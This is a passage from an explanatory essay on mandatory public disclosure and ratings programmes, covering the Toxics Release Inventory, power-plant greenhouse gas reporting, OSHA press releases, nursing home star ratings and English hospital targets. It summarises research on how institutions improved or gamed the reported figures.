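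The law doesn't limit firms' releases or require firms to measure them. A firm without monitoring equipment may estimate its releases by subtracting the amount of a chemical that left in its products from the amount it bought, or by multiplying its output by a standard figure for the industry.

Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s, for the industries and chemicals that the law covered throughout. EPA also reports a 54 per cent fall from 1998 to 2023, while the American economy grew by 74 per cent. But nobody had collected comparable figures before the first reports, which covered 1987, so researchers can't tell whether releases were already falling. They also have no matching records from similar plants that didn't have to report, whereas New York's death rates could be compared with those in Massachusetts and the rest of the country.

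The later figures also reflect changes that have little to do with publicity. According to EPA, electric utilities accounted for the largest fall in air releases between 2014 and 2023, as they released less hydrochloric and sulphuric acid. Both acids come from burning coal, and many coal plants closed or fitted new pollution controls in those years.

### Reductions on paper

A plant can report lower releases without polluting less. Suppose it estimates that 2 per cent of the solvent it uses evaporates, and then an engineer using a different method estimates 1 per cent. The reported figure halves, although the plant releases as much solvent as before. The new method may well be more accurate, but a firm has more reason to look for one when the old method makes the firm look bad.

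Reporting thresholds can have a similar effect. A plant that uses 10,500 pounds of a cleaning solvent and releases 4,000 has to report the 4,000. If it uses 9,900 pounds the next year and releases 3,800, it no longer has to report that solvent, so a real reduction of 200 pounds looks like one of 4,000. Bennear (2008) estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* that up to 40 per cent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts could come from plants dropping below the thresholds.

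A plant may also replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one, which lowers the reported total whether the substitute is safer or more dangerous. Even swaps between listed chemicals are hard to judge, because a pound of a mild irritant adds as much to the headline total as a pound of a carcinogen.

Changes in the law can also raise the total. According to EPA (2024), reported releases rose by 1 per cent in 2022 because many natural gas processing plants had to report for the first time.

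De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the air releases firms reported with readings from EPA air monitors. The monitors didn't always show reductions as large as those reported, and the firms' figures for lead and nitric acid looked especially doubtful. Monitors are an imperfect check, since they also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report. Still, the fall in releases reported to the inventory is not reliable evidence of an equal fall in pollution.

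### Investors, neighbours and other rules

Because there were no earlier figures on pollution, some researchers used share prices, which had good records. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) examined share prices on the day in June 1989 when EPA first released the inventory. It used an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price with the change predicted from the whole market's movement. If a share usually moves in line with the market, and the market rises by 1 per cent while the share rises by 0.7 per cent, the difference of 0.3 percentage points is the part to explain. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. Investors had evidently learned something unwelcome, perhaps that lawsuits or clean-up costs were more likely than they had thought.

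Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, examined whether companies polluted less after their share prices fell. The companies whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Pressure from investors could explain this, but the companies that surprised the market may instead have had easier cuts still to make. The emissions figures again came from the companies themselves.

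Other environmental rules were tightening at the same time. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Emissions*, Bui (2005) tried to separate their effect from the effect of disclosure at American oil refineries. She concluded that disclosure may have contributed to the fall in toxic releases, but that part of the fall was probably a by-product of older rules on ordinary air pollutants. For example, a refinery that seals its tanks to meet a smog rule also releases less benzene, which is one of the chemicals in the inventory.

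If neighbours had been paying attention to the inventory's figures, house prices should have reflected them. Bui and Mayer (2003), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, found that neither the first publication of the figures nor later reductions had a significant effect on local house prices in Massachusetts. Buyers may already have known which towns had dirty factories, or they may not have heard of the inventory or known how to interpret its figures.

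*Information Disclosure Policy* (Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, 2010) gives some support to the last possibility. It compares states that did little more than pass on the figures with states that analysed them and published reports the public could follow. The estimated health risk from releases fell more in the states that analysed the data. Those states may also have been stricter with polluters in other ways, so the reports may not account for all of the difference.

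Together, these studies make it likely that the inventory reduced pollution somewhat, but none gives a trustworthy estimate of how much. Investors are a more plausible cause of the reduction than neighbours.

### Greenhouse gases from power plants

Unlike the inventory, a later American programme can be studied using emissions figures from before it began. Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year have had to report their emissions since 2010. EPA publishes the results on a searchable website but sets no limits through the programme. Power plants already reported their emissions to the government, and those figures were public but hard to find and use. The programme therefore mainly made existing information about these plants more visible, which makes it a better test of publicity than most hospital report cards.

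Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, tracked the carbon dioxide released per megawatt-hour of electricity at 2,055 coal, oil and gas power plants from 2004 to 2018. After 2010 this emission rate fell by 7 per cent at plants in the programme compared with those outside it, or about 130 pounds per megawatt-hour for a typical reporting plant. In other versions of the calculation, the fall was between 4 and 10 per cent.

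Investors again seem to have mattered. The rate fell by 14 per cent at plants owned by companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and by about 6 per cent at other plants.

Cheap natural gas is a rival explanation. Gas became much cheaper relative to coal in these years, and coal and oil plants in the programme were more likely than those outside it to change their main fuel. Yang and colleagues question why cheap gas would make a coal plant just above the reporting threshold more likely to switch than one just below it. However, they compared all reporting plants with all the others, and the reporting plants were mostly much larger. Their reply would be strong if they had compared only plants close to the threshold. A large coal plant may have had more to gain from cheap gas than a small oil-fired one that runs a few days a year.

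When companies owned plants on both sides of the reporting threshold, emission rates fell at the plants that had to report and rose at those that didn't. Yang and colleagues estimated the rise at 25 to 56 per cent, depending on the calculation, and concluded that companies were moving emissions to where fewer people would look. They found no significant change in companies' overall emission rates.

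That is the study's net result, but it is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. Take a company whose large plant produces a million megawatt-hours a year and whose small plant produces 10,000, both at 2,000 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour:

| | Change in emission rate | Change in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Large plant, in the programme | −7% | −140 million pounds |
| Small plant, outside it | +56% | +11 million pounds |

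If each plant's output stays the same, the company's emissions still fall by more than 6 per cent. Plants below the threshold are so small that a higher emission rate there would not cancel the improvement at a large plant. For that to happen, the companies would also have had to shift a lot of generation to small plants or buy more of them.

The company-level test is also imprecise. Only about 50 of its 744 yearly records came from the comparison companies, which had no reporting plant. The more careful of its two estimates is compatible with anything from a 7 per cent fall to a rise of more than 20 per cent, so the reduction at individual plants may also have produced a reduction at company level that the test could not detect. The estimated increase at small plants depends on the same few comparison companies, and in one of the two calculations it is only borderline significant.

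A lower emission rate also may not mean lower total emissions, since a cleaner plant may run for longer. Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues examined the same programme and found that affected companies reduced their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) more than other companies did, but found no such difference in total emissions.

Both problems, moving pollution below a threshold and improving a ratio instead of the total, come from the design of the rule. Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, advises governments to make reporting rules cover as many sites as possible. A lower threshold means more paperwork for small firms, but it leaves fewer sites where pollution can go unreported.

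### Notices about drinking water

Households can't usually choose who supplies their tap water, so a water company has little reason to fear losing them. Even so, American suppliers have had to tell customers each year since the late 1990s what contaminants they found and whether they broke any health standards. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to send the report to customers directly, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice.

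Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared the change in violations at large suppliers, which had to mail the report, with the change at small ones, which didn't. Mailing reduced total violations by 30 to 44 per cent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 per cent. Both groups were already testing their water and sending the results to regulators, so measurement is unlikely to explain the extra improvement. But large and small suppliers differ in money and expertise, and anything else that helped large ones after 1998 would look like an effect of the mailing.

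Suppliers take their own samples, so they can sometimes avoid a violation by taking more. Under the bacteria rule of the time, a large supplier broke the standard if more than 5 per cent of its samples in a month tested positive. Three positive samples out of 40, or 7.5 per cent, would be a violation, but another 20 clean samples would bring the rate down to exactly 5 per cent, which would not. Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead (2009), in *Sampling Out*, found signs that some Massachusetts suppliers were taking extra samples to avoid violations. They didn't show that this explains the earlier result, and the tactic applies to only one kind of violation.

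### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, relies on its own inspectors' findings rather than figures from employers. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect fewer than 1 per cent of workplaces a year. In May 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. David Michaels, who became head of the agency later that year, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

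OSHA sent its press releases to local newspapers and trade magazines. After an inspection in 2009, for example, it proposed penalties of $73,275 against a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and the local paper reported it the same day, including details such as missing guardrails.

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, examined what happened at other workplaces nearby. Employers who attract large penalties differ from those who don't, so he used a regression discontinuity design, comparing inspections with penalties just above and just below the cutoff. A site with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that OSHA is more likely to publicise the larger penalty. The design works only if nobody can move a penalty across the cutoff. OSHA had not told employers where the cutoff was, and Johnson found no unusual cluster of penalties on either side.

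The regional offices didn't follow the rule strictly. In an earlier draft, Johnson (2017) found that crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Later inspections of workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres found 0.45 fewer violations if the first site's penalty had been just above the cutoff. To get the effect of a press release itself, he divided one figure by the other:

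0.45 ÷ 0.26 = 1.7 fewer violations per inspection

Inspectors found an average of 2.36 violations near sites just below the cutoff, so this is a reduction of 73 per cent.

Several checks suggest that the effect is real. Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve, even if they were nearby, and there was no effect at cutoffs that OSHA didn't use. Before 2009, the effect appeared in the two groups of states that already used the $40,000 cutoff, but not elsewhere. A press release might change who complains to OSHA, but the results also held for inspections that the agency had planned in advance.

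The size of the effect is less certain. The draft's estimate of 0.45 fewer violations is unlikely to be due to chance, but a simpler version of the same calculation gave 0.63. Dividing by about a quarter also makes any error in these figures about four times as large.

The result for injuries needs the same caution. In the draft, crossing the cutoff reduced inspections prompted by a death or several hospital admissions among nearby workplaces by 0.13 over three years, or 47 per cent. Dividing by 0.26 gives 0.5 fewer inspections per press release, which is more than these groups of workplaces had on average to begin with. Fewer people probably got hurt, but the true effect is likely to be smaller than this estimate.

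### Comparing a press release with an inspection

Johnson's best-known claim is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release. He explained the calculation to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), an article in a trade magazine. In the three years after a release, OSHA inspects about 311 workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and violations at these fall by 30 per cent. Earlier research had found that an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by up to 48 per cent. The rounded figures give:

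311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48 = 194 inspections

The published figure of 210 is slightly higher. The figure in the 2017 draft was "at least 40", mainly because it included only workplaces within five kilometres, of which OSHA inspected about 20.

This comparison overstates the relative benefit of press releases, because it counts only an inspection's effect on the inspected site. Inspections can also deter violations elsewhere. Johnson himself cites Shimshack and Ward (2005), who found that a pollution inspection ending in a fine substantially reduced violations across the state. OSHA also can't publicise violations it hasn't found, so it couldn't save money by replacing inspections with press releases. The sensible reading is that announcing a large penalty adds a good deal to the effect of an inspection that has already taken place, at very little cost.

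Johnson thinks a reminder that OSHA inspects workplaces was not the main reason employers improved. If employers had used the releases as a guide to what inspectors look for, they should have fixed the particular faults mentioned, but other violations fell at least as much. He found improvement only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Workers there could use the bad news to demand safer conditions, even at workplaces without a union of their own. Releases also had more effect where local papers covered them.

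Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release with improving it. Comparing sites on either side of a cutoff answers much of this objection. It is harder to dismiss his other complaint, that the policy singled out employers with a large penalty and ignored those with many small violations, who may be just as dangerous to work for.

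### The programmes in 2026

Federal law still requires the Toxics Release Inventory, and in February 2026 EPA expanded it to cover another of the long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS. Businesses that handle as little as 100 pounds of the chemical must report it, and the first reports are due in July 2027, according to EPA's *Businesses Now Required to Track and Disclose Releases of PFHxS* (2026). Congress also requires the yearly water reports, so EPA can't abolish either requirement by itself.

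Greenhouse gas reporting is less secure, because EPA created the programme by regulation. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, proposed in September 2025, would end reporting for 46 types of source and suspend most of the remaining requirements, those for oil and gas, until 2034. In February 2026 the agency postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions from March to 30 October. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) describes this as the only change, so the duty to report remained in force while the agency worked on the proposed cuts. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, reported that the delay affected about 8,200 large emitters and that EPA expected to settle the repeal by October.

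Some of the companies that report want to keep the federal reporting programme. Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data*, an August article for the campaigning website DeSmog, says the oil and gas industry was trying to weaken the rules on methane while saving the programme, which it relies on. New York State has adopted its own reporting rule, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *New York Finalizes Greenhouse Gas Reporting Requirements for Major Polluters*. If the federal programme ends, researchers could run a study like the Welsh league table one, using power plants' fuel records to check whether emission rates rise again once the public figures disappear.

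OSHA's press releases were based only on an internal instruction, and the first Trump administration dropped the policy. ENR's *OSHA's First Trump-Era Press Releases Omit Sting For Employers* reported that the agency issued no releases between 19 January and 23 February 2017, then resumed by praising a safety partnership. OSHA has since returned to naming employers. Its *News Releases* (2026) lists a Pennsylvania brick manufacturer that faced $496,000 in proposed fines in August 2026 for exposing workers to silica dust.

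## Nursing home star ratings checked against independent records

Inspectors supply part of each American nursing home's rating, and the home itself has supplied much of the rest. The first kind of evidence is also used in OSHA's press releases, and the second in the Toxics Release Inventory, which consists of factories' own figures. Researchers can compare the two parts of a home's rating and check the home's figures against payroll records and hospital bills.

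The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, produces the ratings. It launched a website of nursing home results in 1998, according to *Incorporating staffing instability in the nursing home Five-Star Staffing Composite*. In 2007, a senator asked why it was easier to shop for a washing machine than for a nursing home, and CMS added ratings of one to five stars in December 2008.

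### How a home gets its stars

CMS starts a home's rating with the inspection. A team of health professionals arrives unannounced about once a year and spends several days checking everything from medication to the kitchen. CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) assigns 4 penalty points for an isolated fault that could do more than minimal harm, and at least 150 for a widespread fault that puts residents in immediate danger. CMS adds up the points from recent inspections and complaint investigations, then ranks the homes within each state. The best 10 per cent get five stars, the worst 20 per cent get one, and the rest are split equally among two, three and four.

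A home then gains a star if its staffing rating is five stars and loses one if it is one star. Its rating for quality measures, such as the share of residents who have a serious fall, works the same way. The total can't go above five or below one, and a home with one star from the inspectors can gain only one more. Until July 2022, a four-star staffing rating also earned the extra star.

Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016), in *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, give the example of a home whose overall rating changed three times in 2009:

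| | Inspection | Staffing | Quality measures | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| April | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| June | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| July | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

In June the inspectors returned and gave the home a better rating. In July it gained another star without a new inspection, because the quality measures it reported now earned two stars and it no longer lost a star for them. In the same study, 125 homes went from three stars for inspection to five overall because of figures they reported themselves.

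Homes have less control over their ratings now than they had then:

| Part of the rating | Source in 2009 | Source in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Inspectors | Inspectors |
| Staffing | The home's own statement | The home's payroll records, which CMS can audit |
| Quality measures | The home's own assessments of its residents | Mostly the same assessments, with some measures from Medicare claims |

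Claims are the bills that hospitals and other providers send to Medicare. Under the 2023 rules, five of the 15 quality measures came from claims and ten from the homes' assessments.

### Better scores and more residents

Ratings rose quickly where they were based on data that homes reported themselves. Han and colleagues found that the share of homes with four or five stars for quality measures rose from about 40 per cent in 2009 to 60 per cent in 2013. Staffing ratings also rose, and the share of homes with four or five stars overall went from 35 to 55 per cent. Inspection ratings stayed flat, but they would have stayed flat even if care had changed, because CMS gives five stars to a fixed share of homes in each state.

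Residents and their families, or the people advising them, seem to have used the ratings. Werner and colleagues (2016), cited by Han and colleagues, found that after the ratings came out, one-star homes' market share fell by 8 per cent and five-star homes' share rose by more than 6 per cent. This is clearer evidence of the selection pathway than most hospital studies have found. It also means a home could attract residents by reporting better figures, true or not.

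### Profits, inspections and complaints in California

To find out whether the gains were real, Han and colleagues examined 1,219 Californian homes from 2009 to 2013. Homes with three stars overall made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, and homes with five stars made $16.88. For a home with 87 residents, about the average in the study, the difference is roughly $200,000 a year. A home that gained two stars wouldn't necessarily earn all of that, since five-star homes may also have had richer residents or better managers.

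The researchers measured each home's financial stake as the gap between the average profit at its inspection rating and the average profit at the highest overall rating it could reach. Homes with more at stake gained more stars from the figures they reported themselves. But the rating rules create some of this link, because a home with five stars from the inspectors has no stake on this measure and cannot gain a star, while a home with three has the largest stake and can gain two. Some of the same pattern could therefore appear even if every home reported honestly.

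The homes' own figures were also only weakly related to what inspectors found. The correlation between the two in the same year was about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation between a home's own figures and its next inspection was −0.09. If the homes had really improved, inspectors should have noticed some of it. However, inspectors also look at things such as food and residents' rights, so the two ratings could differ even if both were accurate.

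Complaints to the state provided another check. Among homes with five stars overall, those that had needed their own figures to get there had more complaints:

| Stars from inspectors, for homes with five stars overall | Average number of complaints |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 4.1 |

Homes with three stars from the inspectors had similar numbers of complaints whether they ended up with one star overall or five. Only homes that went from four stars to five overall had significantly fewer complaints than other homes with the same inspection rating, so some of their improvement was probably real.

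This check somewhat favours the inspectors' ratings, because CMS includes confirmed complaints in the inspection score. Complaints would therefore match inspection ratings better than self-reported ratings even if every home reported honestly. Han and colleagues also counted complaints without considering how serious they were.

### Where the figure of 6 per cent comes from

Han and colleagues then estimated how common inflation was. They first picked out the records that looked honest, where each record covered one home in one year. A record qualified if the home's self-reported figures had not raised its overall rating and the home had fewer complaints than was typical of homes with similar self-reported scores. By this test, 1,345 records looked honest and the other 3,033 were suspect.

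From the honest records, the researchers estimated how a home's overall rating depended on factors such as its size, ownership and financial stake. They then calculated the highest rating each suspect home could plausibly have, using the most generous end of each estimate's 95 per cent range. They classed a home as a likely inflator if its actual rating was higher still, which identified 184 homes, or 6 per cent of the suspect records. With a less generous 90 per cent range, there were 379, or 12.5 per cent.

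*Nursing Homes Gaming System to Improve Medicare Star Ratings* (Hellegaard, 2018), a university news article, reported the result as at least 6 per cent of nursing homes. The figure is actually 6 per cent of the suspect records, or 4 per cent of all records. It is a lower bound because the method catches only the most blatant cases. If a home deserves three stars but the model's upper limit for it is four, it can inflate its rating to four undetected. A home that hid bad figures to avoid losing a star could even be placed in the honest group.

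The method could also wrongly flag honest homes, so the true figure may not be higher. By definition, no home in the honest group had gained a star from its own figures, so the model had no examples of homes that had earned one honestly. Some of the 184 may have earned theirs by having plenty of nurses. The study gives good reason to distrust the self-reported scores of those years, but only a rough estimate of how many homes inflated them.

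### Falls that homes left out

Hospital bills are a more direct check than complaints. When a resident goes into hospital, the nursing home must complete an assessment that records any falls with a major injury, such as a broken hip. The hospital separately bills Medicare for treating the injury. If the bill shows a serious fall and the home's assessment doesn't, the home has failed to report it.

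Sanghavi and her colleagues at the University of Chicago matched these two sets of records for 2011 to 2015. They counted only residents who went back to the same home after treatment, so the home had ample opportunity to learn what had happened. According to UChicago Medicine's *Significant underreporting in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website*, they identified 150,828 serious falls, of which the homes had reported 57.5 per cent.

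Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, extended the work to 2017 and to pressure ulcers, or bedsores. Across 13,179 homes, staff had reported 60 per cent of long-stay residents' serious falls and 68 per cent of the severe ulcers that put residents in hospital. The homes that reported the fewest falls looked safer on the public website:

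| | Homes that reported fewer than half of falls | Homes that reported at least 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of serious falls reported | 33% | 94% |
| Hospital stays after serious falls, per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Published rate of serious falls | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Average rating for quality measures | 3.69 stars | 3.52 stars |
| Average inspection rating | 2.69 stars | 2.84 stars |

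The nursing homes that were worst at reporting falls had a published fall rate about 30 per cent lower than the homes that were best at it, although nearly as many of their residents went to hospital after a fall. This affected their star ratings only slightly, because falls are one of many measures.

Some of the misreporting may not have been deliberate. States where homes were better at reporting falls tended to be worse at reporting ulcers, which doesn't fit a simple division between honest and dishonest homes. Some staff may have been careless, or may not have corrected the form after learning how bad an injury was. Families comparing homes get a misleading figure whether or not the errors were deliberate.

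The same problem appeared a decade later. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office at the federal health department, identified 42,236 serious falls that led to a hospital stay in the year to June 2023 (*Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, 2025). Homes had failed to report 18,369 of them. Homes with published fall rates of 2 per cent or less had left out almost two-thirds of these falls, compared with about a third at homes with published rates of 5 per cent or more. One large five-star home in New York had reported three of its 13 falls, and its published rate was 1.3 per cent, compared with a national average of 3.4.

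Five-star homes left out 45 per cent of falls and one-star homes 43 per cent, so a high rating was not a sign of honest reporting. For-profit homes left out more than non-profit ones (45 per cent against 39), which suggests that money played some part. Differences between states were much larger, from 21 per cent in South Dakota to 61 per cent in California, so training and supervision may matter more than ownership.

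### Extra staff while the inspectors are there

Homes once reported their staffing when inspectors visited, as the home in the 2009 example did in June. CMS began publishing payroll-based figures in spring 2018. Williams, Zheng and White found in *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (2019) that homes had about 17 per cent less nursing time at weekends than on weekdays, and 38 per cent less registered nurse time. CMS now rates homes on their weekend staffing too.

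Daily payroll records also show that staffing rises around inspections, which makes them a bad time to measure it. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, compared staffing around inspections with staffing at the same home on the same day of the week in the same month. On the peak day, nurses worked a combined 10.2 hours more than usual, and nursing assistants 6.6 hours more. An average home has about 80 residents and provides 3.85 hours of nursing time a day for each, so the total increase is roughly 5 per cent. The day after the inspection ended, staffing fell back to normal or slightly below. A home that accurately reported its staffing at inspection time could therefore still overstate its usual level, although this doesn't show how much the old figures exaggerated staffing.

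Homes also reduced their workload. New admissions fell by 9 per cent on the peak day, and the number of residents sent away for less than two weeks rose by 4 per cent. Most of these residents went to a hospital and then came back to the same home.

Inspections are supposed to be a surprise, but managers whose home hasn't had one for a year know that another is due. It is less clear whether they learn the actual date. Chen and Dillender had reliable dates only for the end of inspections, so they couldn't show that homes reacted before the inspectors arrived. Inspections last several days, so managers have time to call in extra staff after one begins. But managers often set staff rotas ahead of time, and the temporary departures peaked earlier than the extra staffing, both of which suggest that homes had advance warning.

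Inspection results can also be out of date. After the pandemic interrupted visits, CMS was still using some inspections that were more than 45 months old. In July 2025 it stopped counting the third most recent inspection and gave three-quarters of the weight to the latest one, as CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) explains.

### Evidence that the ratings reflect real care

Inspection ratings still help to identify the better homes. Chen and Dillender tested this with 5.6 million Medicare cases. Healthier patients may choose better homes, so a simple comparison of death rates would mislead. The researchers instead compared patients who lived nearer to a highly rated home with those who lived nearer to a poorly rated one, because patients are more likely to enter a home close by. The two groups had a similar predicted risk of dying based on their age and illnesses, but those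 who lived nearer to a highly rated home were less likely to die.

Chen and Dillender estimated that going to a home with an above-average rather than a below-average inspection rating cut the chance of dying within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5 per cent. The difference was larger among homes that added fewer staff for inspections. But inspection ratings explained only about a tenth of the variation in homes' effects on mortality, so a family that relied on them could easily choose the worse of two homes.

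Inspections also led to some lasting improvements. For 14 common types of fault, Chen and Dillender compared homes that inspectors had cited with homes they had not. After some types of citation, care improved in the area concerned and stayed better. Little changed where the standard was vague and the fines were low. Citations can bring fines as well as bad publicity, so this isn't evidence that publicity alone works.

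The self-reported part has less support. Williams and colleagues found that homes with higher ratings for quality measures had more staff according to payroll records, so those ratings weren't entirely made up. But *Nursing Home Compare Star Rankings* reports only a weak link between stars and the number of residents who needed emergency or hospital care that better nursing might have prevented. Some of the rise in scores after 2008 was probably real, but none of these studies shows how much.

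### CMS tries to make the figures more accurate

CMS has replaced some of the homes' own figures, most notably with payroll data, and penalised homes for getting others wrong. If an audit finds that a home's records don't support the hours it claimed, CMS cuts its staffing rating to one star for three months. *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, published in 2026, argues that the official measures of staff turnover still miss a growing number of short-term workers.

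Another change concerned antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to keep residents quiet. CMS leaves residents with schizophrenia out of its measure of antipsychotic use, so a home could lower its published rate by recording schizophrenia in people who didn't have it. In January 2023 CMS began to audit these diagnoses, and a home with false ones gets one star for quality measures for six months. CMS also decided to check homes' reports against claims, which raised the national rate of antipsychotic use from 14.64 to 16.98 per cent. Homes may not have hidden all of this additional use, because the old measure covered only the seven days before each assessment. The new measure entered the star ratings in January 2026, according to *CMS Posts Updates to the Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* by AHCA/NCAL, a trade association for nursing homes.

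CMS also has a policy of raising the thresholds for quality-measure stars every six months by half of the average improvement in scores. If the average score rises by 40 points, for example, a home needs 20 more points for the same rating. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User's Guide for July 2026 Refresh* describes a recent increase. Raising the thresholds slows the rise in star ratings, but it doesn't distinguish real improvement from inflated scores, so inflation by some homes raises the thresholds for honest homes too.

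It is hard to say whether reports of falls have become more accurate. Homes left 42.5 per cent of serious falls out of their reports in 2011–15 and 43 per cent in 2022–23, which suggests no progress. Among long-stay residents, whose falls count towards the star ratings, the share left out dropped from 40 per cent in 2011–17 to 27 per cent in 2022–23. That looks like an improvement, but the researchers and HHS OIG used different methods to choose which falls to count.

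HHS OIG recommended that CMS make the figures on falls complete and consider similar changes to other measures. CMS agreed to both. It has set up audits of homes' medical records and plans to add hospital claims to the falls measure. But HHS OIG still lists both as unimplemented, with the next update due in January 2027.

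## Quality that the published ratings do not measure

Even if nursing homes reported falls accurately, their published scores would leave out much of what matters to residents. According to the multitasking model, publication can make these unpublished aspects of care worse. This is hard to test because researchers need records of care that officials measured but did not publish. Governments tend to publish what they measure well, and some neglect is never recorded. Researchers also need a comparison group, such as states where publication began later, or the small nursing homes used in *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care*.

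### Two studies of nursing homes

American nursing homes provided a test in 2002, several years before they had star ratings. In April CMS began to publish about ten measures of residents' health in six pilot states, and in November it extended the scheme to the whole country. Inspectors continued to check about 190 aspects of each home. Their findings were also public, but families found them hard to compare, so the test is more about how prominent information was than whether it was public.

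*Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that nursing homes' scores improved on the aspects of care covered by the new measures and got worse on the others. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut staff or other resources, so they seem to have moved effort from one kind of care to another.

A companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, compares 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002, some before the pilot began and some after. In the pilot states, the share of residents with bladder or bowel problems, a published measure, fell by about one percentage point from an average of 4.6 per cent. The share confined to bed also fell, but three other published measures showed no clear change. Inspectors found 1.2 more faults per visit than the trend in other states would predict. The extra faults mainly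 concerned residents' quality of life and the running of the home. Clinical care outside the published measures barely changed. Lu suggests that homes' work on the published measures improved some of this care but took nursing time away from the rest.

Inspectors in the six pilot states didn't find more faults in unpublished clinical care, which suggests that the rise in other faults wasn't simply because they became stricter that summer. A more serious problem is that homes assess their residents' health themselves, while outside inspectors record the faults, so homes could have inflated some of the gain on published measures. Lu also warns that more faults don't prove that care got worse overall, since the published measures may matter more to residents' health.

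Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009), in *Impact of public reporting on unreported quality of care*, studied patients who stayed in a nursing home for a short time after leaving hospital. On measures that were not published, care improved at homes with high published scores but stayed the same or got worse at homes with low ones.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Werner and colleagues studied the care of recovering patients, and Lu found little change in unpublished clinical care either. The declines she found were mostly in areas such as residents' daily lives, which a better system for treating patients would not improve. Her companion paper also covers less than six months of publication, which gave homes time to reassign nurses but perhaps not to train them. Finally, a well-run home may be able to improve published and unpublished areas together, while a struggling one has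 to take staff from the unpublished areas to improve the published ones.

Charitable status did not protect unpublished care. Nonprofit homes had fewer faults than for-profit ones to begin with, but they responded to publication in the same way. Among nonprofit homes, inspectors found about 0.4 more faults after publication began for each additional percentage point of revenue that came from donors. Homes that wanted to impress donors may have concentrated on what donors could see, although only about half of the nonprofit homes had reported their donations. *Ownership and Quality in Markets with Asymmetric Information* (Ben-Ner, Karaca-Mandic and Ren, 2012) found that for-profit homes in Minnesota were worse than others, especially on aspects of quality that residents and families can't easily observe. Ownership may therefore affect the quality of hidden care without affecting how that care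 responds to publication.

### English waiting times

England's star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services depended heavily on waiting times, which those organisations recorded themselves. Nobody audited the figures systematically. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) used inspections, surveys and occasional audits to work out what had gone wrong.

| Target | What some organisations did | How it came to light |
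|---|---|---|
| Reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Recorded slower responses as faster than eight minutes | An unnatural spike in recorded times at eight minutes |
| Deal with emergency department patients within four hours | Cancelled operations and brought in extra staff during the measurement period | Surveys by the British Medical Association |
| The same | Left patients in ambulances outside until staff could see them in time | Inspections |
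| Admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours | Put trolleys in hallways and called them beds | An inspection |
| Keep waits for first appointments and operations below a maximum | Altered waiting lists | Audits, often after pressure from outsiders |
| See new eye patients on time | Cancelled or delayed follow-up appointments | Doctors' and nurses' reports of harm to patients |

Some reported improvements are inflated. The number of ambulance calls should fall gradually as response times get longer, so a large number recorded at eight minutes and very few at nine suggests that somebody has changed the records. A service that reached 70% of patients in time could meet the 75% target by altering five records in every 100. Inspectors found signs of this at a third of ambulance services. When auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts in 2002, they found errors in at least one indicator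 at 19 trusts, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three.

The eye clinic is a clearer case of the multitasking problem. New and returning patients needed the same doctors, but the target covered only the new ones. Staff reports showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years because of the delays, and the true number was probably higher. Cancelling the operations also moved staff from unmeasured to measured work. Keeping patients waiting in ambulances created another risk, because those ambulances couldn't answer new calls.

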